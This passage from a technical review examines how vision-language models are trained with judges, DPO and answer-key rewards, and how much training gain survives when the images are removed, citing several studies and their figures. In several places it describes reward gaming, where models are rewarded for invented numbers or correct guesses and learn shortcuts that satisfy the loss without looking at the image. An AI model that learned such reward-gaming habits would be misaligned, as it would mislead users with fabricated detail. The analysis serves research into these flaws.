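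The argument depends on the reference covering a random selection of facts, but real captions omit some kinds of detail, such as small print and exact numbers, more often than others. If the reference never gives the number of objects, comparing a caption with it can't catch a wrong number. The prompt also tells the reward model to check the caption against the image, which is meant to cover such gaps. But the image-only result suggests that this check contributes little without a reference to guide it.

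A human evaluation moderately supports the reward. On 500 images, the reward's ranking of captions from five models agreed with people's ranking in 61.1% of comparisons. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but they count ties as agreement, which makes a higher figure easier to reach.

Annotators also confirmed 494 inconsistencies with the image in captions from the final version of *VCap*, which was trained on improved references, and 996 in captions from GPT-5.4. The comparison may favor *VCap* because its captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 372 for GPT-5.4. Another model had proposed the possible errors by comparing each caption with those of the other four models, so an invented detail in *VCap*'s longer captions could go unnoticed if no other caption covered the same part of the image.

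### From a missing detail to a learned habit

The refrigerator in the earlier example holds three sauce containers, but its description mentions only "a stack of sauce containers". Suppose a text-only grader scores three answers in training. One repeats the description's wording and gets a 7. The other two claim three and five containers, and each gets an 8 for the extra detail.

Both answers that scored 8 are above the average of 7.67, so a method such as GRPO makes both more likely. The reward favors giving a number, whether or not it is right. A model that counts well may still answer correctly, but one that counts poorly learns to state a number anyway. If this happens with many images, the model may start to invent numbers for new images.

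Researchers have measured parts of this path:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The caption omits a detail | Measured. In the evaluation by Lu and colleagues, annotators confirmed 7,997 omissions in GPT-5.4's 500 captions, or about 16 per caption, though some may count more than once. |
| The omission leads to a wrong reward | Not measured separately. The judges in the check by Zhang and colleagues disagreed on just under 30% of pairs without ties, but the cause is unknown. |
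| The wrong reward produces a habit | Measured for other flaws in the reward. Xing and colleagues observed collapsed and padded captions, and Tang and colleagues found falling correctness under a rising reward. |

None of these studies follows one kind of omission through all three links. A direct test would use images of countable objects and two sets of captions that are identical except that one leaves out all numbers. Two copies of a model would train on the same questions, the first with rewards computed from the full captions and the second with rewards computed from the captions without numbers. Both would then describe new images. If the second copy made more counting errors than the first but no more errors about colors or positions, the omission would be the likely cause.

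## Training with the images removed

Blind training removes all the image information, not just the part lost when rewards are computed from captions. Researchers keep the questions, answers and training method the same but remove every training image or replace it with a blank one. They then test the trained model with real images. If it improves as much as a normally trained model, the training images contributed little to the normal model's improvement.

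Researchers have tried training without images using two common methods. In one, a model learns from preference pairs, whose labels often come from a judge. In the other, it earns a reward when its final answer matches an answer key.

### How a preference loss can fall without the image

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an answering model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model but calculates each answer's score from the answering model's own probabilities:

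score(y) = β log [π(y | I, Q) / π_ref(y | I, Q)]

loss = −log σ(score(chosen) − score(rejected))

Here π(y | I, Q) is the probability that the model writes answer y given image I and question Q, and π_ref is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before training. The score measures how much more likely training has made the answer. The constant β controls how far the model moves from that copy.

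At the start of training, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer 100 times more likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, the scores become +0.46 and −0.46, and the loss falls to 0.34.

The formula doesn't require this change to depend on the image. A model that makes the chosen answer more likely only when the image supports it can get the same loss on this pair as a model that favors the same wording whatever the image shows. As with reward models, relying on the wording is often easier than using the image.

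### DPO with and without images

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (June 2024) tested whether this happens in practice in *MDPO*. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open VLM, on 10,000 GPT-4V-labeled preference pairs from Silkie, an early version of the VLFeedback data. They then repeated the training with all the images removed. On MMHal-Bench, whose questions tend to provoke hallucinations, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

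Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model preferences that ignore the image. The result fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because training with the images hardly helped either. It raised the model's score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 and lowered the share of answers with hallucinations from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two answers in 96. Training without the images can easily match such a small gain. The reward models that Li, Wen and colleagues trained without images provide stronger evidence that the text is enough on this kind of data.

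### Comparing one answer under two images

To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues added a second comparison that keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. The chosen answer should become likelier with the true image than with a damaged one:

image loss = −log σ(score(chosen, true image) − score(chosen, damaged image))

A model that favors the chosen wording equally under every image gets a difference of 0, so this loss stays at 0.69. The damaged image is a random crop of less than 20% of the original, so it resembles the original but lacks much of the evidence for the answer.

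They also added an anchor. DPO rewards only the difference between two scores, so a model can lower the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The researchers observed that the chosen answer did often become less likely. The anchor pushes its score above a fixed value δ, which they set to 0:

anchor loss = −log σ(score(chosen, true image) − δ)

Their method, mDPO, adds these two losses to the ordinary DPO loss. The table compares it with DPO on Bunny and on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Object HalBench counts answers that mention an object not in the image, and AMBER's coverage is the share of the image's objects that an answer mentions.

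| Model and training | MMHal-Bench: score | MMHal-Bench: hallucinated answers | Object HalBench: answers with absent objects | AMBER: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, before training | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA, before training | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
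| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

With mDPO, both models hallucinated less than before training and less than with DPO. Part of Bunny's improvement may come from including less in its responses, because its coverage fell by 8 points. That explanation doesn't apply to LLaVA, whose coverage rose slightly.

On MMHal-Bench, the anchor alone improved Bunny's score over DPO by 0.08 and the image loss alone by 0.22, but both together improved it by 0.68. A likely reason for the larger combined gain is that the image loss, like DPO, depends only on a difference, so the model can lower it by making the answer less likely under the damaged image without making it more likely under the true one.

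About half of the 0.68 gain comes from one type of question, which contains a false claim about the image. Bunny's average score on these questions was 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. One would expect this improvement from a model that has begun to check text against the picture, but the benchmark is split into eight question types, and this one has only about 12 questions.

The image loss may also allow a shortcut in which the model learns to recognize cropped images and makes every answer about them less likely, without checking what the answer claims. Replacing the crop with a similar image that makes the answer false would rule this out, but such images are harder to obtain.

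### Later tests of mDPO

Bunny and LLaVA-v1.5 are now old, and a later comparison on newer models was less favorable to mDPO. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, compared several methods on three models, using the human-corrected pairs of RLHF-V. Their own method, MISP-DPO, trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely with the true image than with three other images. It selects those three from a large collection so that they differ from the true image in different ways, such as in objects, colors or layout. The table shows the share of answers with hallucinations on MMHal-Bench.

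| Model | Before training | DPO | mDPO | Three random images | MISP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 37.5% | 49.8% | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1% | 11.5% | 14.9% | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.3% | 18.8% | 21.3% | 16.7% | 13.5% |

Ordinary DPO, which has no image loss, led to fewer hallucinations than mDPO on all three models. The gap was only about three answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but about twelve for LLaVA. Comparing the true image with three random ones didn't consistently improve on DPO either. MISP-DPO beat DPO on two models and tied with it on the third.

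Li, Wang and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so their test of mDPO isn't neutral. They trained mDPO with its original β of 0.1 and their own method with 0.5, although their method also did worse at 0.1. They also say mDPO's images were damaged by a diffusion process, but Wang and colleagues, who developed mDPO, cropped them.

The results still show that DPO without an image loss can reduce hallucinations considerably, but the models may not have learned to use the images better. The rejected answers in RLHF-V contain a VLM's typical mistakes, so a model could hallucinate less just by avoiding phrases that are often false. Training on the same pairs without the images would show how much of the improvement depends on them, but the comparison doesn't include such a run.

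Other successors from 2025 vary the same idea. CHiP adds more detailed comparisons of the text, while S-VCO and Re-Align find or create contrasting images in other ways. In the tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, CHiP led to fewer hallucinations than DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B but not on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Rewards from an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers with a program instead of a judge's preferences. The model writes several answers to a question with a known solution, often in mathematics or science. The program compares each final answer with the solution and gives a reward if they match. An algorithm such as GRPO then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

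The reward almost always reflects accurately whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't measure how the model reached it. A model that guesses an angle correctly gets the same reward as one that reads it from the diagram, a problem that also arose in VisionThink. Blind training is an extreme case, because every correct answer must come from the text or from luck.

### Physics and mathematics with black images

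In *SEEPHYS PRO* (May 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of removing images during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 physics problems and, separately, on about 22,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5-mini had filtered both sets to keep only problems that need their images. For the blind runs, the researchers replaced all training images with black ones. They tested every model with the real images.

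Their physics benchmark presents each of 1,000 problems in four versions. In Level 1, the text contains everything. Level 2 moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram. Level 3 also moves the values and labels there, and Level 4 puts the whole problem into one image, with the question in handwriting. A model that learns to read diagrams should improve most at the later levels. Qwen3-VL-4B did not:

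| | Before training | Normal training | Blind training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (all text) | 9.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| Level 4 (all image) | 6.4% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Gap in points | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

Blind training improved accuracy at least as much as normal training. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the real images helped. The accuracy gap between the levels widened in both runs, largely because accuracy roughly doubled. Level 4 accuracy was 65% of Level 1 accuracy before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training, so the models relied on text about as much as before.

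On two mathematics tests, MathVerse and MMK12, training without images often produced a large part of the gain from training with images, and sometimes matched or slightly exceeded it. Images mattered more on some physics tests, and Qwen3-VL-4B did clearly better on PhyX and OlympiadBench when trained with them.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the blind gains to patterns across many problems. A circuit question may be unsolvable without the diagram that gives the resistances, but a model that tries thousands of such questions can still learn which formulas usually apply, what range the answers fall in and which options have the wrong units.

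To test this, they also deleted part of the training text. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest blind gain on MathVerse fell from about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted to almost zero with all of it deleted, and on MMK12 from about 19.0 points to less than one. Deleting only one kind of text, such as numbers or formulas, usually left some of the gain. In mathematics, the answer options mattered most, but no single kind of text explained the gains in physics.

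This shows that blind training depends on the text. It doesn't show that the text provides only shortcuts, because deleting the text also removes the chance to practice ordinary reasoning, such as setting up an equation.

Another possible explanation is that the models only learned to format their answers correctly. To test this, the researchers measured how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved after the point where 90% of its answers had the right format. It still gained 21.2 points on MMK12 with normal training and 19.1 with blind training. On MathVerse, it gained 9.6 and 3.9 points, so the images contributed more than half of the gain on that benchmark.

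All of these mathematics gains are based on the best result that each run reached at any checkpoint. Choosing the best of many test results overstates the gains, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The comparisons are therefore better evidence that blind training works than of how well it works.

### Geometry with blank, random and gray images

Two other groups tested blind training on Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (April 2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with blank images, with random images from other problems, and with the right images but most of the question text removed. Accuracy on the normal test rose in all three cases, but ordinary training still gave the best average result across several benchmarks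 for this model.

Training on the images without the text had no clear advantage over training on the text without the images. Zhang and colleagues find this surprising, because many of the diagrams contain the given values and mark the unknown quantity, so some problems should still have been solvable without the text. They take this as a sign that current training makes poor use of images. They think training without images improved results because some answers rest on an imagined diagram but still contain correct reasoning, and rewarding these answers strengthens that reasoning.

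In October 2026, Ye, Jiang and colleagues measured the effect more precisely in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K three times under each of four conditions and tested it on 601 new problems, with and without images. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the problems with images and 6.8% without them. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Training input | Gain, tested with images | Share of the normal gain | Gain, tested without images |
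|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Caption instead of the image | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
| Gray image | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

The share for training with no image has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 67%. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training with gray images produced 78% of the normal gain (64% to 92%), but each condition was run only once.

Only some of this improvement came from the model learning to give answers that a program could read. Before training, the 3B model gave no readable answer to 104 of the 601 problems, but on the other 497, training with gray images still produced 51% of the normal gain (36% to 64%).

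Most of the gain from blind training disappears when the test images are missing, as the last column of the table shows. If the model had only learned which answers are common, most of the gain should have remained. The blind-trained model had become better at solving problems with an image, although it had not seen one in training.

Training with gray images taught the model, among other things, to use visual information it could already perceive. Ye and colleagues showed the models pairs of plots, each with a marked point, and asked for the point's coordinate. The two plots in a pair had different answers, and a model had to get both right. Accuracy rose by 14.3 points after normal training (interval 10.2 to 18.8) and by 13.8 points after training with gray images (interval 9.6 to 18.2).

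Removing the images only at test time shows how much a trained model uses them, but it can mislead about what the model learned from. Here, the normally trained model would lose almost all of its improvement, which might suggest that it learned from the images. 'Blind' training, which removes the images during training, checks that directly and shows that about half of the improvement was possible without them.

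### A task that requires looking

The same study then used a task where text is almost no help. Each image shows labeled points on a coordinate grid, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. In one image, this point is K8 at (−1, −1). In a second version of the image, K8 is at (6, −1) and everything else is the same, so the answer to the same question changes from −1 to 6.

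Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 46,080 times without the images and was right 133 times, or 0.3%. The researchers then trained it on 2,880 questions about images with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate and half for the label of the right point. They tested it on 200 questions about new images with 20 points.

Besides the conditions with real and gray images, another condition gave the model the real image with a caption. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had written the captions without access to the questions. Before training, the model answered 58.0% of coordinate questions correctly from the caption alone for images with 8 points, and 44.5% for images with 12. In all conditions, half the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format. The table shows results after 30 training steps, averaged over the same three random seeds, in tests with the image alone.

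| Training input | Correct answers in training, at step 30 | Accuracy on new images | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 42.5% | |
| Real image | 97–99% | 74.8% | +32.3 |
| Real image and caption | 97–99% | 54.5% | +12.0 |
| Gray image | 2–5% | 39.5% | −3.0 |

Training with gray images now produced none of the gain seen with real images. Over four seeds, the advantage of real images over gray ones was 35.4 points (95% interval 32.3 to 38.4). One real-image run continued to 100 steps and reached 87.5%, a gain of 45.0 points (36.5 to 54.0).

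The models trained with gray images almost never gave a correct answer in training, so they had hardly anything to learn from except the format. Their failure confirms that a model can't earn the reward on this task from the text alone, but it doesn't show what a model learns when it could earn the reward from either the text or the image.

The condition with captions shows this better. Those models received the real images and earned the same reward as the models without captions, but they gained only 12.0 points (5.1 to 18.9), compared with 32.3, a gap of 20.3 points (16.3 to 24.3). Supplying the captions at test time didn't close the gap. The three models then scored 61.0% to 65.5%, below every model trained on images alone, though captions of 20-point images are also less useful.

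Ye and colleagues' conclusion that these models learned to read the caption is probably too simple. The untrained model answered only about half of the coordinate questions from the captions, but the trained models got nearly all training questions right. They must have become much better at reading captions or used the image for the rest, and the 12-point gain with the image alone suggests they used the image to some extent.

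The study also bears on whether a model perceives images poorly or makes poor use of what it perceives. The part of the model that processes images stayed frozen throughout this experiment, so the rest of the model received the same visual information before and after training. The gain must come from better use of that information, since this training couldn't have removed a limit set by weak perception.

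A practical remedy is therefore to add questions that require looking at the image to ordinary training data. When coordinate questions made up one-third of the mix, accuracy on the 20-point images in the development set rose by 27.5 percentage points. It rose by 33.0 with coordinate questions alone and fell by 1.0 with ordinary data alone. With the mix, accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same as before training (51.9% and 50.9%), whereas training on coordinate questions alone lowered it to 41.9%. Each result comes from a single run.

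The skill also carried over to a separate set of coordinate plots the researchers had made earlier. Whether it would carry over to photographs is unknown. Changing one fact and knowing the new answer is easy in a generated plot but much harder in a natural image.

### Biased labels and silent rewards

Both methods train the model toward good answers without requiring it to use the image. DPO's loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely, and a model graded against an answer key is rewarded when its final answer is right. If the text is enough for either, training can succeed without the images. The image loss in mDPO and the paired coordinate plots both address this by keeping the text fixed and changing the image, so the model can no longer succeed from the text alone.

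The difference is that the preference labels may come from a judge that favors text. If the judge prefers the answer with the invented park name, the label is wrong, and better use of the image would move the model away from that label. An image loss doesn't correct this, because it treats the chosen answer as true and raises its probability when the model is given the real image.

An answer key would mark the invented name as wrong, but it can't distinguish a correct reading of the image from a correct guess. The model is never rewarded for a false final answer, though it may learn methods that fail when guessing stops working. Correcting the labels would therefore help stop rewards for false answers, but stopping rewards for correct guesses requires different questions.

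### From a biased judge to more hallucinations

The concern is that text dominance in judges will make the models they train hallucinate more. This involves several steps, and some have stronger evidence than others.

Zou and colleagues found that the judges they tested often preferred fuller answers that were wrong. The next step in the argument is that this preference produces wrong training labels. GPT-4V's labels in VLFeedback sometimes differed from people's, but nobody has determined how many of these disagreements come from text dominance.

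The results are mixed for the third step, from the labels to the trained model. After DPO on GPT-4V's labels, LLaVA-v1.5-7B hallucinated more on MMHal-Bench (57% to 65%) but less on Object HalBench (54.7% to 49.0%). Bunny hallucinated less on MMHal-Bench and more on Object HalBench, but its changes were too small to mean much.

DPO on the human-corrected pairs used by Li, Wang and colleagues lowered the rate on MMHal-Bench for all three models, with LLaVA's falling from 51.0% to 37.5%. Faulty labels from the judge would explain this contrast, but the two studies also used different graders and different numbers of pairs, and the small corrections in RLHF-V may make its pairs easier to learn from.

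The best evidence concerns the loss. Wang and colleagues trained two models with DPO and mDPO on the same labels, and both models hallucinated less with mDPO. This suggests that ignoring the image during training contributes to hallucination, although later tests did not find the same advantage for mDPO. The comparison doesn't test the judge's effect, because both methods used the same labels.

The link from a judge's text dominance to more hallucinations in the trained model is an inference, because none of these experiments varies only the judge. A test could have GPT-4o label the same pairs twice, once unaided and once with BIRCH, which makes it check each answer's claims against the image. One copy of a model would then be trained on each set of labels. If the copy trained on the unaided labels hallucinated more, and the extra hallucinations resembled the details that GPT-4o had wrongly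 preferred, the judge would be the likely cause.

A model can also start making more errors about images when no judge grades its answers. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K for 400 steps with real images and an answer key, this time also training the part that processes images. In two runs, accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but the model became worse at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate. It solved 45.5% of the pairs testing this skill before training and 40.7% and 41.3% afterward, and the confidence intervals for both declines exclude zero.
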